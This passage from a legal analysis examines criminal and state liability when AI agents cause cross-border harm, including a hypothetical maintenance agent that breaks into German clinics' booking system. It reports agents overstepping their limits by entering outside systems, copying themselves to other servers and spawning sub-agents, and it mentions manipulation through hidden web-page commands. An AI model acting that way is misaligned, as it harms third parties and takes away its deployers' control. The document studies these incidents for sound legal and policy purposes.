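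Shortly before the interviews, the Wall Street Journal reported that the US Justice Department had refused to help France investigate X. In a letter quoted by Reuters, the department accused France of using criminal law "to regulate a public square for the free expression of ideas". The refusal covered several requests, including attempts to compel interviews with Musk and X executives, according to Brussels Signal's *US Justice Department refuses to help French counterpart investigating X* (2026).

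The report is probably right, but it rests on a letter that only the Journal is known to have seen. The Paris prosecutor's office said it had no knowledge of the letter, according to CP24 (2026). Fortune (2026) reports that the French had also suggested to American authorities that someone might have deliberately stirred up the deepfake controversy to raise the value of X and xAI before a stock market listing.

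Musk did not attend. On 7 May prosecutors passed the case to investigating judges and asked them to place Musk, Yaccarino and three companies under formal investigation, the stage before a possible trial in France. If they ignored a summons, the judges could issue a warrant that would also place them under formal investigation, according to Reuters' *Paris public prosecutor opens judicial investigation into Elon Musk and X* (2026). Musk had called an earlier stage of the case politically motivated.

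The judges do not seem to have acted on the request by late August. Noude (2026) reported at that time, in *Elon Musk*, that Johanna Brousse, who heads the prosecutors' cybercrime section, was still calling in a forthcoming book for Musk to be placed under formal investigation.

France has not publicly asked for anyone's extradition, and the United States would be unlikely to agree, since it has already refused to help arrange an interview. Denying the Holocaust is not a crime in the United States, so that part of the case would fail the dual criminality test. Distributing child sexual abuse images is a serious crime there, but the Justice Department objected to the investigation as a whole. France can still try people in their absence, and a French warrant could make travel in Europe risky for them.

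### Prosecution in the clinic case

German prosecutors would look first at the Singapore firm's staff. If the logs contained no warning before the break-in, none of them committed a hacking offence. That would leave negligent bodily injury to the patient, which carries up to three years in prison. Prosecutors would have to show that the person who set the agent's permissions should have foreseen an injury to someone, and that the failed booking system caused the patient's injury.

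They would then have to get that person extradited from Singapore to Germany. The two countries have cooperated before. In 1995 Germany surrendered Nick Leeson, the trader whose losses had destroyed Barings Bank, to Singapore. Under reforms that Singapore passed in 2022, an extraditable crime must generally carry a maximum sentence of at least two years. In Singapore, the maximum is two years for negligently causing "grievous" hurt and six months for lesser injuries, so the request might just qualify if the patient was badly hurt. It could still fail if the arrangements between the two countries do not cover crimes of negligence.

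But if the IT manager knew that the agent was entering strangers' systems and let it carry on, that could amount to conditional intent under German law. Disrupting a computer system that is essential to a business carries up to five years in prison. Singapore could also bring its own prosecution, because its Computer Misuse Act applies to people who were in Singapore at the time, even if the computer was elsewhere. It would have to prove actual knowledge, which is more than Germany requires.

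Executives at the US developer face much less risk. They did not choose the agent's task or permissions, and a German prosecutor would have to identify a personal failure, such as an order to release the model even though it had broken into outside systems during tests. Even then, ordinary carelessness that injures someone is not generally a crime in the United States, so an extradition request based on negligence would probably fail the dual criminality test. An executive who had knowingly helped a customer attack the clinics would face a much greater risk, and the United States could extradite that executive even if he or she were a US citizen.

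German courts rarely try someone who is absent, so without extradition the case would probably stall. But if the Singapore manager travelled to Paris, Germany could use a European Arrest Warrant, which replaces ordinary extradition between EU countries and is much faster. France also punishes negligent injury, so the dual criminality requirement would be unlikely to block his surrender to Germany.

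Germany has no corporate criminal law, but its authorities can fine a company up to 10 million euros if a manager intentionally committed a crime while acting for it, or up to 5 million if the manager was negligent. If the Singapore firm had no assets in Europe, the fine would be as hard to collect as the fines against Clearview.

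## When does an AI agent's act count as the act of a state?

So far, the parties who might answer for the harm have all been private people or companies. Governments use AI agents too, and they pay contractors and hacking groups that use them. If one of those agents disabled the German clinics' booking system, Germany might have a claim against another state, which it could pursue without having anyone extradited.

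The rules are in the Articles on State Responsibility, which the International Law Commission (ILC), a UN body of legal experts, completed in 2001. They are not a treaty, but courts and governments treat most of them as customary law. Under Article 2, a state is responsible for conduct that is attributable to it and breaches one of its international obligations. Boutin's *State responsibility in relation to military applications of artificial intelligence* notes that a state can be responsible for a breach before anyone suffers damage, but not for damage without a breach. The same principles apply when the wrongful act involves AI, as a legal analysis of autonomous weapons explains (Alternatives Humanitaires, 2026). Most of the writing on attribution and AI concerns such weapons, but the same rules apply to an agent that maintains computers.

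A state can act only through people, so the law has to say whose conduct counts as the state's own. *Who Acts When Autonomous Weapons Strike?* (Gaeta, 2024) quotes Roberto Ago, whose reports shaped the Articles, to show that this link is purely legal and does not depend on who physically caused what. According to *Military Artificial Intelligence and the Principle of Distinction* (Pacholska, 2022), the state of mind of the people who acted is also irrelevant in principle. Nobody wanted the break-in, which was the main obstacle in the criminal case against the Singapore firm's staff but does not prevent attribution.

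### Whose conduct counts

Four of the Articles matter most for AI agents. Article 7 adds a rule about conduct that exceeds instructions, which is important because agents often do things nobody asked for.

| Article | Whose conduct counts | What happens if they exceed their instructions | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | State organs, such as ministries, armed forces and local authorities | It still counts if they were acting in an official capacity (Article 7) | Tax officials deploy an agent |
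| 5 | Bodies that the law empowers to exercise public authority | The same | A company that runs a prison uses an agent to manage the prisoners |
| 8 | People who act on a state's instructions, or under its direction or control | It often doesn't count | An intelligence service tells private hackers to attack a target with an agent |
| 11 | Anyone whose conduct the state later acknowledges and adopts as its own | It counts as far as the state adopts it | A government declares a hacking group's operation to be its own |

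Article 7 covers only officials and bodies with public authority, and Gaeta points out that it is a common mistake to apply it to private people under Article 8. The ILC's commentary explains that a state that gives private people lawful instructions does not normally accept the risk that they will carry out those instructions unlawfully. But if the state effectively controlled what they did, it is still responsible even if they ignored a particular instruction.

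Adoption under Article 11 takes more than approval. In 1980 the International Court of Justice (ICJ), the UN's main court, ruled on the seizure of the US embassy in Tehran by militants in November 1979. It held that the militants' act was not at first Iran's, but became Iran's when the country's leader, Ayatollah Khomeini, endorsed the occupation and decided to prolong it. *Treaty-Following AI*, a proposal for building AI agents that obey treaties, suggests that a state might tacitly endorse an agent's conduct by continuing to supply it with computing power. That test seems too easy for a victim to meet, at least if the government does not know what the agent is doing.

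### How much control is enough

Most disputes arise under Article 8, because governments rarely leave written orders for the groups they support. The ICJ set the test in *Nicaragua v. United States* (1986). The United States had paid, armed and trained the contras, rebels who were fighting Nicaragua's government. Nicaragua argued that this support made the contras' abuses acts of the United States.

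The Court disagreed. *Autonomous Cyber Weapons as AI-Enabled Digital Harms* (Nayak, Malik and colleagues, 2026) summarises the ruling as holding that financing, organising and equipping the contra rebels, selecting their targets and planning an operation as a whole were not enough. Nicaragua had to show that the United States had "effective control" of the operations in which the abuses took place. The United States was still responsible for its own support of the contras, and for the mining of Nicaraguan harbours by people acting on its instructions.

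The ICJ confirmed this test in the *Bosnian Genocide* case (2007). In July 1995 Bosnian Serb forces killed more than 7,000 men and boys at Srebrenica. Serbia had supplied those forces and paid many of their officers, but the Court found no proof that Serbia had ordered or effectively controlled the massacre. The genocide was therefore not Serbia's act, although Serbia had broken a separate duty to prevent it.

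The UN tribunal for the former Yugoslavia proposed a looser test in the *Tadić* case (1999). Under this test, the acts of an organised armed group count as the state's if the state has "overall control" of the group. The state must help plan or coordinate the group's military activities as well as fund them, but it need not direct each operation. The ICJ later rejected this as a test of state responsibility because it allowed too weak a connection between the state and the act.

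A group can also count as a state organ if it depends on the state so completely that it is merely the state's instrument. This "complete dependence" makes the group's conduct attributable to the state without proof of control over each operation, but courts rarely find it. The argument failed in the Bosnian case partly because the Bosnian Serb leaders had disagreed with the government in Belgrade over strategy, which was evidence of a real margin of independence.

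### Can an AI system itself be a state organ?

According to the ILC's commentary on these rules, an act of a state "must involve some action or omission by a human being or group". Lawyers disagree about what follows if an AI agent does something that no official ordered or expected.

Boutin argues that human conduct must have helped to cause the breach. If an operator really controls a system, the operator's conduct provides the link to the state. If a system acts by itself once somebody activates it, or if an operator approves its recommendations without being able to judge them, the link is the conduct of the officials who decided to use it and set its limits. Today's agents fit this description. She sees a difficulty only with future systems that develop beyond human control, because their connection with any human decision might be too weak. She dislikes the possible solution of saying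 that such a system acts under the state's direction within the meaning of Article 8, because it treats a machine as an independent agent with something close to legal personality.

Gaeta thinks the difficulty is imaginary. If the decision to deploy a system is a sufficient link when an operator has no realistic chance of stopping it, it should also be sufficient when nobody can stop it at all. In any case, the ILC deliberately left causation out of the rules on attribution. However sophisticated an AI system is, it remains a tool of the people who use it, and if they act for a state, what they do with it is attributable to that state. She also warns that otherwise a state could avoid responsibility for an unlawful attack by blaming software that nobody can explain.

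Pacholska reaches the same result under current law, through the commander who decides to use the weapon. But she worries that this may be unfair to the commander. Suppose a thoroughly tested weapon malfunctions in the conditions for which the army tested it. If the state's responsibility depends on the commander having acted wrongly, an officer who did nothing unreasonable may face a military court. She therefore proposes that future law treat fully autonomous weapons as "agents" of the state, a term the ICJ defined in 1949 as covering any person through whom an organisation acts.

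Samuli Haataja, a legal scholar quoted in *Treaty-Following AI*, argues that Articles 4 and 5 could already cover AI agents, because they refer to an "entity" and an entity needs no separate legal status. *Treaty-Following AI* adds that the commentary requires only "some" human action, and somebody will usually have configured and prompted the agent.

*Who Let the Bots Out* (2024), an article on the legal forum Verfassungsblog, rejects these readings. It argues that words such as "organ" and "entity" were always meant to identify the people behind the conduct, and that the lack of a rule against including machines is not a legal basis for including them. Article 7 does not support these readings either, because it concerns officials who exceed their authority, not machines that do. But the article accepts that a state is responsible for today's systems through the officials who deploy them.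 For a fully autonomous system, the article would rely on the state's duty to prevent harm.

The textual objection is persuasive, but it makes little difference as long as some official chose to deploy the agent. Nayak and colleagues consider that case settled by Article 4, regardless of what carried out the individual action. Oddly, their own draft treaty clause would be more lenient to states. It would excuse a state whose system met a standard of human control if the harm came from an action outside the system's programmed limits. Article 7 does not excuse a state when its officials exceed their instructions.

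The dispute affects what Germany would have to prove. If the agent's break-in is itself the state's act, Germany only has to show that the break-in was unlawful. If the state's act is an official's decision to deploy the agent, Germany must also connect that decision to the break-in. Gaeta can largely ignore this problem because she writes about weapons. Launching a weapon is an attack whatever it hits, but switching on a maintenance agent is not. The connection between the official's decision and the break-in could be very weak if the agent created other agents and one of them did the damage months later.

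### Does the power to stop an agent amount to control?

*Treaty-Following AI* makes another argument for attribution, based on Article 8. It relies on the *Tallinn Manual 2.0*, an influential guide by legal experts to international law in cyberspace, which treats the ability to order an end to an operation as a sign of effective control. A state that deploys an agent writes its instructions, supplies its tools and computing power, and should be able to switch it off, whereas a state that backs a militia can usually only threaten to withdraw its support later. The paper also argues that an agent is "completely dependent" on a state if it can't keep running without that state's computers, though it acknowledges some tension between this claim and its concern about "lawless" agents.

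The ICJ's reasoning in *Nicaragua* is a problem for this argument. The Court accepted that the contras had at one stage depended heavily on American help, but asked how far the United States had actually used the potential for control that this gave it. By the same reasoning, a state that could switch off an AI agent but has never done so has only potential control over it.

The argument is weaker still if the state cannot stop the agent. The agent may have copied itself to servers that the state doesn't run, or a group that the state pays may be running an open-weight model on its own computers. In both cases the agent doesn't depend on the state's computers, and the state can't shut it down. In other cases the state could shut the agent down but has no chance to do so in time. An agent can disable a booking system within minutes, and OpenAI, which could presumably have stopped the agent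 that entered Australia's Medicare portal, recorded the intrusion only weeks later.

Taken literally, the argument would also make states responsible for too much. If Congress passes the AI Kill Switch Act, the US government could have developers' most powerful models shut down. If the power to stop an agent were enough to make its acts those of the state, the United States would become responsible for what private customers worldwide did with those models, and governments would have a reason not to acquire such powers.

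The power to stop an agent is better evidence of control when officials know what the agent is doing. If they see in the logs that a contractor's agent has entered a German system and they deliberately let it continue, they are exercising that control. This argument is mostly unnecessary when a ministry runs the agent itself, because Article 4 already covers the officials who deployed it, and losing control of the agent later does not undo their decision to deploy it.

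### Intention and causation

Buchan (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Prohibition on the Use of Force*, divides the inquiry into two steps, first attribution, or whether the state acted, and then what its act caused. Whether intention matters at the second step depends on which rule the state allegedly broke. Three rules could apply to the clinics.

The best-known rule is the ban on the use of force in Article 2(4) of the UN Charter. A growing number of states accept that a cyber operation can be a use of force if its effects are comparable to those of an ordinary armed attack. Buchan would also require the effects to be fairly serious. An agent that disabled one booking system probably would not meet this standard, even if a patient was injured as a result, but one that shut down hospitals across Germany might.

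Most commentators think that force must be intentional, and those who examine the question closely usually require an intention to use force against the particular state that suffers it. On that view, a state would not have used force if its maintenance agent accidentally shut down every hospital in Germany. Buchan disagrees and points to the American bombing of the Chinese embassy in Belgrade in 1999, which happened because the pilots had outdated maps. China called it a flagrant breach of international law "whether deliberate or not". This is weak evidence about Article 2(4), because China expressly cited its sovereignty and the protection of diplomats but not the ban on force. Recent statements on cyber operations support him better. Australia and New Zealand, for example, consider effects that were "intended or reasonably expected".

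He uses causation to limit this rule. A state would be responsible only if the harm would not have happened without its conduct and was closely enough connected to it. The first condition is easy to meet if a ministry deployed the agent, since there would have been no break-in without the agent. For the second, courts have variously asked whether the harm was direct, proximate or reasonably foreseeable. The ministry would benefit from a directness test, because it could point to the many steps the agent chose for itself. Germany would do better under a foreseeability test, at least for deployments after the incidents of summer 2026.

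An outsider may have manipulated the agent, for example with commands hidden in a web page. Marques, a researcher in law and cybersecurity, argues that such manipulation does not normally break the chain of causation, because the common techniques are well documented and a state should expect them. Only highly sophisticated or unprecedented manipulation might break it.

The rule against intervention bars a state from coercing another in matters that the other is entitled to decide for itself. Buchan accepts that intention is a critical element of intervention, so an accidental break-in is unlikely to breach the rule.

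The duty to respect another state's sovereignty fits the clinic case best. In its 2021 position on cyber operations, Germany argued that impairing the functioning of systems on its territory can violate its sovereignty, unless the effects are negligible. The usual statements of the rule don't mention intent. But Britain, for one, denies that sovereignty is a separate rule that a cyber operation can break, so a government might admit the facts and still deny a breach.

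The responsible state could also plead force majeure under Article 23, meaning an irresistible force or unforeseen event beyond its control that made it materially impossible to obey the law. Gaeta doubts that states could easily meet these strict conditions in cases involving autonomous weapons. The defence is unavailable to a state that has assumed the risk of the event, and Germany could argue that a ministry assumes that risk when it gives an agent unrestricted access to the internet.

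### Four versions of the clinic case

Whether the act counts as a state's depends heavily on who deployed the agent. In each version below, the agent enters and disables the booking system although nobody told it to.

| Deployer | Is the break-in attributable to the deployer's home state? | What could change the answer |
|---|---|---|
| A ministry | Yes, under Article 4 | Very little, unless an official deployed the agent for purely private purposes |
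| A contractor that maintains the ministry's computers | Probably not | The ministry's staff directed the agent's work, or the contractor was exercising public authority |
| A hacking group that the state funds | Probably not under the ICJ's test | Proof that the state directed this operation |
| A firm with no connection to the state | No | The state adopts the break-in as its own |

The state would probably answer for the break-in if its own staff ran the agent, but not if a contractor ran the same agent to do the same work on the same computers. Looking after a ministry's computers is an ordinary commercial service, so Article 5 doesn't apply. It would apply if the contractor was deciding visa applications under powers given to it by law, and the agent broke into the clinics' records to check an applicant's medical history. The ministry's instructions covered only maintenance, so they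 probably wouldn't make the state responsible under Article 8. A government could therefore reduce its exposure by outsourcing its agents, though a court would look at who actually ran them, whatever the contract called the parties.

If the deployer is a hacking group, a state's money and equipment are not enough to make the group's act the state's own. Germany would have a better case under the *Tadić* test, provided that the group was organised and the state helped to plan its activities. Under the ICJ's test, Germany would need evidence about this particular operation, which is hard to find when even the hackers did not plan it. Germany could instead complain about the support itself, as Nicaragua successfully did. The funding is the state's own act, but Germany would still have to show that it was unlawful.

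In the original version of the case, where the firm is unconnected to the state, a subsidy or an operating licence would not make the AI agent's act an act of Singapore, so Germany would have to show that Singapore had failed in its own duty to prevent the harm.

### The espionage campaign of 2025

Anthropic described the hackers who had used Claude as "state-sponsored", but that is not a legal category. The term could describe intelligence officers, contractors or a group that merely receives money, and the answer under the Articles differs for each.

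If the operators were Chinese officials acting in that role, the campaign was China's act under Article 4, even if Claude did 80 to 90% of the work, as Anthropic estimates. If they were contractors, attribution would depend on whether an official body had ordered or effectively controlled this campaign. In March 2025 the US Justice Department charged employees of i-Soon, a Chinese hacking contractor, alleging that they had carried out some break-ins at the request of China's security ministries and others on their own initiative, hoping to sell the ministries what they stole.

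The agent's autonomy is a smaller problem here than in the clinic case, because people chose the targets and wanted the result. There is no public evidence about who gave the orders. Anthropic's confidence that the group was Chinese helps with tracing, but a court would need proof of the relationship between the group and the state.

Even with that proof, a victim's government would have to show that the act broke international law. It has no general ban on peacetime spying, and states disagree about whether copying data from a computer abroad violates sovereignty. Disabling a hospital's systems would be easier to call unlawful than reading a company's email.

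Nayak and colleagues reviewed eleven past cyber operations that governments or technical experts had linked to states, and found comparatively strong technical evidence but almost no legal consequences or compensation. One of the operations, the 2017 NotPetya malware attack, caused an estimated $10 billion in damage across 65 countries.

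## What must a state do to stop agents under its jurisdiction from harming other states?

In the original clinic case, the break-in is not an act of Singapore, the United States or Ireland, because private companies built, deployed and hosted the agent. Germany could still have a claim against any of these home states that failed to take reasonable steps to prevent or stop the break-in. International lawyers call this standard due diligence.

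Due diligence is a duty of conduct, so a state that does everything it reasonably can has met it, even if the harm still happens. In the *Bosnian Genocide* case, the ICJ held that Serbia broke its duty to prevent genocide because it had influence over the Bosnian Serb forces and did not use it. The court did not require proof that Serbia could have saved anyone.

The same reasoning applies to private companies. In the climate change proceedings that ended in July 2025, some governments argued that emissions by private companies were not acts of the state. The International Court of Justice answered that this question does not arise, because the wrongful act is the state's own failure to regulate the companies. So Germany would have to prove that Singapore owed a duty covering this kind of harm and that a reasonable government would have done more, but not that Singapore controlled the firm.

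### Where the duty comes from

One of the earliest cases concerned the *Alabama*, a warship that a private shipyard near Liverpool built for the Confederacy during the American Civil War. The Confederacy used it against the North's merchant ships. Britain was neutral and had received American warnings, but moved to detain the ship only after it had sailed. In the arbitration that followed, Britain argued that due diligence meant the care governments ordinarily take in their domestic affairs. According to the International Law Commission (2001), the tribunal seemed to prefer a broader American definition, and it criticised Britain for overlooking a neutral state's duty to amend laws that were too weak. The case depended on special rules for neutral states, but the point about weak laws matters for AI because a government could not easily excuse its failure to halt an agent by saying that it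 had never given itself the power to do so.

In *Trail Smelter*, sulphur fumes from a private smelter in British Columbia damaged crops and trees in Washington State. In 1941 an arbitral tribunal held that no state may let others use its territory to cause such injury in another state, if the case is "of serious consequence" and the evidence is clear and convincing. It also set limits on the smelter's operation. Canada had already agreed to pay for the damage, so the tribunal did not have to decide whether Canada had been careless. The award is therefore a better guide to how serious the harm must be than to how much care a state must take.

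Albania's responsibility in *Corfu Channel* (1949) depended on what it knew. Two British warships hit mines in Albanian waters in 1946, and more than 40 sailors died. Britain could not prove that Albania had laid the mines. But Albania watched that stretch of coast closely, so the ICJ concluded that it must have known about them, and it had not warned the ships. The Court said every state has a duty not to knowingly let others use its territory for "acts contrary to the rights of other States". It added that a state does not automatically know everything that happens on its territory. But a foreign victim can rarely collect evidence there, so it may rely more heavily on circumstantial evidence.

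In *Pulp Mills* (2010), Argentina complained that Uruguay had authorised two mills on the river between the two countries. The ICJ found that Uruguay had failed to inform and consult Argentina properly before giving permission, but it did not find that the mill in operation had unlawfully polluted the river. So a state can breach the procedural part of the duty without any proof of damage. The Court also held that a state must adopt suitable rules, enforce them vigilantly, and assess the effects of a risky industrial project in advance.

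The International Law Commission tried to turn such rulings into general rules in its 2001 articles on preventing transboundary harm. The articles cover activities that carry either a high probability of significant harm or a low probability of disastrous harm. Harm is "significant" if it is more than detectable, even if it is not serious or substantial. The state must require prior authorisation for such an activity and base its decision on a risk assessment.

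The International Law Commission measured a state's care by what is expected of "a good Government". Richer states with more developed institutions must do more, though every state owes a minimum of vigilance. States must also take more care over more dangerous activities. The Commission recalled a 1986 chemical accident in which a fire at the Swiss company Sandoz polluted the Rhine. Switzerland acknowledged that it had not regulated the industry diligently enough. This is the closest of these precedents to the clinic case, because a private company caused the damage unintentionally.

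The articles never became a treaty. The UN General Assembly only took note of them (Pemmaraju, 2023, *Articles on Prevention of Transboundary Harm from Hazardous Activities*).

The climate opinion gives the fullest account of what due diligence requires. A state must have legislation, administrative procedures and a means to enforce them against public and private operators. It must actively seek scientific information about the risk, take account of international standards (including non-binding ones), and notify and consult other states where necessary. The standard rises with the probability and seriousness of the harm, and with the state's capabilities. The opinion was unanimous, but it is advisory and deals with the environment. The Court called the standard "stringent" for climate change because the scientific evidence is so strong, and there is much less evidence on AI agents.

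### Does the duty cover digital harm?

The 2001 articles apply only to harm that an activity causes through its "physical consequences". The Commission included these words mainly to exclude the effects of monetary and similar policies, such as a change in interest rates that hurts a neighbouring country. An AI agent that disables a booking system differs from such policies because both the servers and the patient's injury are physical.

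But the Commission also wanted the harm to follow from the physical nature of the activity, not from a later policy decision. In its example, the articles cover the risk that a weapons stockpile will explode by accident, but not the risk that someone will use the weapons in a war. By analogy, an agent that goes wrong by itself fits the articles better than one that a hacker deliberately misuses. Even so, treating a bad choice by software like an explosion is a stretch, and a court could reasonably refuse to do it.

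Germany could instead rely on the broader duty in *Corfu Channel*, which says nothing about physical consequences. States disagree about whether that duty binds them when the harm travels through computer networks. In 2015 a UN group of government experts agreed on a voluntary norm, usually called norm 13(c). It asks each state not to let anyone, to its knowledge, commit internationally wrongful acts from its territory by means of information technology. Moynihan (2023), in *Unpacking due diligence in cyberspace*, collected governments' statements on whether international law also requires this:

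| Position | States | Reasons or wording |
|---|---|---|
| Binding duty | Costa Rica, the Czech Republic, Estonia, Finland, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, the Netherlands, Norway, Poland, Sweden, Switzerland | Most rely on *Corfu Channel*, and many derive the duty from sovereignty |
| No binding duty, or none yet | Argentina | "there is no obligation of due diligence when it comes to cybersecurity" |
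| | Israel | The idea has not yet become a binding rule for cyber operations |
| | New Zealand | "not yet convinced" that a duty specific to cyber operations exists |
| | United Kingdom | States call it a non-binding norm, so there is too little practice to prove a rule |
| | United States | It has not found enough practice that states follow out of legal obligation |
| Undecided | Canada | It calls the principle an "expectation" and wants to study it further |

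Moynihan counted more than 25 states that had referred to a binding obligation by 2023. The African Union and the EU issued common positions supporting such a duty in 2024, so most states that have taken a position probably now favour it. But most states outside those two groups have published nothing, and the sceptics include the United States and Britain, which have a great deal of cyber power and many AI companies.

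Sceptics have a respectable legal argument that no general duty of care automatically extends to every new technology. McDonald (2019), then a lawyer at the British Foreign Office, maintained that a state must exercise due diligence only where a specific rule, such as a treaty provision, requires it. Moynihan adds that Albania had conceded the principle in *Corfu Channel*, so the two sides never argued about it. In the *Bosnian Genocide* case, the ICJ expressly declined to decide whether states have a general duty to prevent others from breaking international law.

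On the other side, *Cyber due diligence in international law* (Dias and Coco, 2022) calls the idea of "cyberspace" a fallacy. If computers are simply tools, the existing rules apply to harm done with them, and nobody needs to show that states have created a separate rule for the internet. This seems the better starting point, because it would be odd if a state had to stop a gang on its territory from wrecking a foreign hospital with explosives but not with software. But the argument works only if *Corfu Channel* states a general rule.

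Even supporters of a binding duty disagree about what it requires. The *Tallinn Manual 2.0* says that the duty exists and applies when a state knows or should know about a cyber operation with seriously adverse consequences for another state, though some of its experts would have accepted a lower threshold. Under the Manual, the state must then take feasible measures to end the operation, but it does not have to prevent operations in advance or monitor its networks for them. New Zealand thinks that any binding duty should require actual knowledge, while Norway, Sweden and Switzerland accept that a state can breach it by failing to learn what it should have known.

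Norm 13(c) is also hard to apply to private companies because it refers to internationally wrongful acts, which they normally cannot commit. France avoids this problem by asking whether the operation would have violated another state's sovereignty if the territorial state had carried it out itself. This test reopens the dispute over whether sovereignty is a separate rule that a cyber operation can break.

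The International Law Commission may eventually settle some of this. It took up due diligence as a separate topic in 2025, and its first report, published in 2026, acknowledged that the duty's legal character is unclear, according to UNIDIR's *Due diligence in early practice, the International Law Commission agenda and cyberspace* (2026). Ridings, the New Zealand lawyer who leads the project, has asked whether the climate opinion could lead to a general duty not to harm other states. In *Statement on the First Report on Due Diligence in International Law*, Oyarzábal (2026) warned his fellow members against copying rules from environmental law into other fields without checking that they fit. The Commission worked on state responsibility for decades, so a quick answer is unlikely.

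### What a state would have to do about AI agents

Just Security says international law "arguably" obliges states to take care when they allow companies to develop and deploy agents on their territory, whether the danger is malfunction or misuse. How much a state must do depends mostly on whether its duty is only to stop harm it knows about or also to prevent harm in advance.

| Measure | If the duty is only to stop known harm | If it is also to prevent harm |
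|---|---|---|
| Halt an agent that is causing harm | Yes, so far as feasible | Yes, and the state should create the necessary powers beforehand |
| Warn the affected state | Probably, if the state knows of a continuing danger | Yes |
| Make companies report incidents | No | Probably, at least for serious ones |
| Require tests before release | No | Probably, for the most dangerous systems |
| Require cloud providers to check customers | No | Possibly, in proportion to the risk |

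The power to halt a system has the firmest legal basis. But a state that waits for a complaint will usually be too late to help the first victim, because an agent can disable a booking system within minutes. The narrow duty is more useful if the agent goes on to other targets or copies itself to other servers. The previous section discussed the concern that governments might avoid acquiring a power to switch off models, but a state that refused to acquire one could breach its own duty to prevent harm.

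A state's duty to warn depends on what it knows. OpenAI knew about the Medicare intrusion for about four weeks before it told Australia, but there is no public sign that the US government knew. If only actual knowledge counts, a state has a reason not to ask its companies questions. Oyarzábal wants the Commission to examine more thoroughly the alternative standard, what a state "ought to have known", and points out that states can be expected to know more as technology improves.

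Mandatory incident reports would be a cheap way for a government to learn what it ought to know. They would have to cover intrusions during tests and modest harm as well as catastrophes. The proposed AI Kill Switch Act would not require such broad reporting. The government would also need to pass the information on quickly. OpenAI's warning about the Medicare intrusion took nine days to reach Australia's prime minister. A contact point between governments could avoid some of this delay, and even a poor country could afford one. Moynihan suggests that the minimum might be contact details for a few designated officials.

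Testing rules are harder to derive from existing law. The 2001 articles would require a government permit, based on a risk assessment, for any sufficiently dangerous activity. Applied literally, they would require states to license the release of powerful models. Very few governments do this, and a court would be reluctant to find nearly all the others in breach. A more realistic reading is that states must make developers test for dangers experts already recognise, and check that they do. Just Security recommends tests before and after deployment, limits on what agents can do, and human oversight of high-stakes decisions.

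Cloud providers are useful to a government because they can suspend an agent that its deployer cannot or will not stop. *From Compute to Coercion* proposes that the duties a state imposes on them should depend on how severe and likely the harm is, what the provider knows, how much control and leverage it has over the customer, and what means are reasonably available to it. Besides checking customers and keeping records, a provider might have to report specified high-risk activity. The proposal does not claim that international law binds providers directly.

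A state should limit how closely it monitors activity on its territory. UNIDIR notes that in a 2021 report, UN experts asked states to take feasible steps against wrongful activity on their territory but did not expect them to monitor all of it. Moynihan warns that authoritarian governments could use a duty to monitor as a pretext for controlling their citizens. The logs of AI agents may contain people's emails, medical questions and business plans, so general inspection of them would be especially intrusive. It would be much less intrusive to require companies to report a break-in once they discover it.

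### Harm that nobody foresaw

A state is not generally responsible for harm that nobody could have foreseen. The International Law Commission says so explicitly, and Just Security sees this as a possible gap because AI agents may act unpredictably.

The Commission's test is objective. It depends on what a properly informed observer would have known, so a government cannot defend itself by showing that its own officials were unaware of the risk. States must also keep trying to identify dangerous activities. The Commission gives the example of a safe reservoir that becomes dangerous after an earthquake. The duty of prevention then applies to its continued operation. New scientific knowledge can also bring an activity under the duty.

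The incidents of 2026 were a similar turning point for AI agents. In the spring, a government could still have argued that an undirected break-in by an agent was a theoretical danger, but after OpenAI's statement in July, an informed government had to treat it as real. As in the law of negligence, it should be enough for the government to foresee the general kind of harm, without predicting that a particular agent would enter a particular clinic in Hamburg.

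Governments could reply that most of the known intrusions happened in a developer's own tests or training runs, and that the Hugging Face case involved an agent running without the usual filters. This is a fair point about ordinary commercial agents, though in the Australian fitness case, if the allegations are true, the agent was working for a member of the public. An injury to a patient is also harder to foresee than a computer failure, but hospitals have suffered ransomware attacks for years, so the medical consequences of such failures are well known.

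The 2001 articles exclude activities that have only a very low probability of causing significant harm. Whether they cover AI agents therefore depends on whether "the activity" is one deployment or the whole industry. Suppose that each agent in a country has a one in 100,000 chance of breaking into a foreign computer in a given year. The risk from one firm's agent is negligible, but a million agents would cause about ten break-ins a year on average. In the climate opinion, the International Court of Justice told states to assess the cumulative effect of activities that may each be harmless in isolation. That supports looking at the whole industry, if a court is willing to apply the reasoning outside environmental law.

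A state also can't always remove a risk as soon as it foresees it. Parliaments need time to pass laws, and regulators need time to hire people who understand the systems. If the agent had disabled the clinics' booking system in August 2026, Germany could hardly have blamed another government for having no reporting law by then, but by 2028 lack of time would be a much weaker excuse.

### Singapore, the United States and Ireland

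Each of the three home states has a different connection to the break-in. The Singapore firm chose the agent and set its permissions. The agent's software ran on a server in Ireland. The US company built the model and may have run it on its own computers in the United States, in which case the model chose each harmful step there. If several states have jurisdiction over the same activity, the Commission would have each comply with its rules, and cooperate where appropriate. So none of the three could excuse itself merely because another could also have acted.

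Suppose the break-in happens in December 2026 and no government knew about it beforehand. On the *Tallinn Manual*'s reading, none of the three states has yet breached the duty unless it should have known about this particular operation. The loss of 2.3 million euros and the injury to one patient might also fall short of the manual's threshold of seriously adverse consequences, although they would probably count as "significant" under the 2001 articles.

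**Singapore** appears on neither side in Moynihan's survey, but it has endorsed the UN norms together with the other members of ASEAN, the association of Southeast Asian states. It is rich and well governed, so one can expect a lot of it. It makes hacking a crime and has published detailed guidance on AI agents. The guidance helps Singapore show that it took the risk seriously, but is also evidence that it knew about the risk. Germany could argue that guidance is too weak and that Singapore should have made firms restrict their agents' access to outside systems. Singapore would answer that hardly any state does this. Even the EU's AI Act would probably not treat an ordinary IT agent as high-risk. *Alabama* suggests that a state cannot rely on its domestic standards alone, but a tribunal would hesitate to fault Singapore for lacking a rule that Germany also lacks.

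**The United States** would first deny that it owes any binding duty. It could add that even if a customary rule exists, it has consistently objected to the rule and so is not bound by it, an argument that international law accepts only under strict conditions. In earlier disputes, however, the United States argued for a broad standard of diligence in *Alabama* and was the victim in *Trail Smelter*. In 2021, after criminals shut down the Colonial Pipeline, an important American fuel pipeline, President Joe Biden said that Russia had "some responsibility to deal with this", although he had no evidence that the Russian government was behind the attack.

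The American government had the most warning and has the greatest capacity to act. The best-known intrusions of 2026 involved an American developer, and Congress was already considering a bill on the subject. If Germany could persuade a tribunal that a preventive duty exists, its best argument would be that the United States let developers release powerful agents without requiring them to test for this behaviour or report it. But Germany would also have to show that such a requirement would probably have revealed a problem with this model. The United States could blame the Singapore firm's permissions, as the developer would in a private lawsuit.

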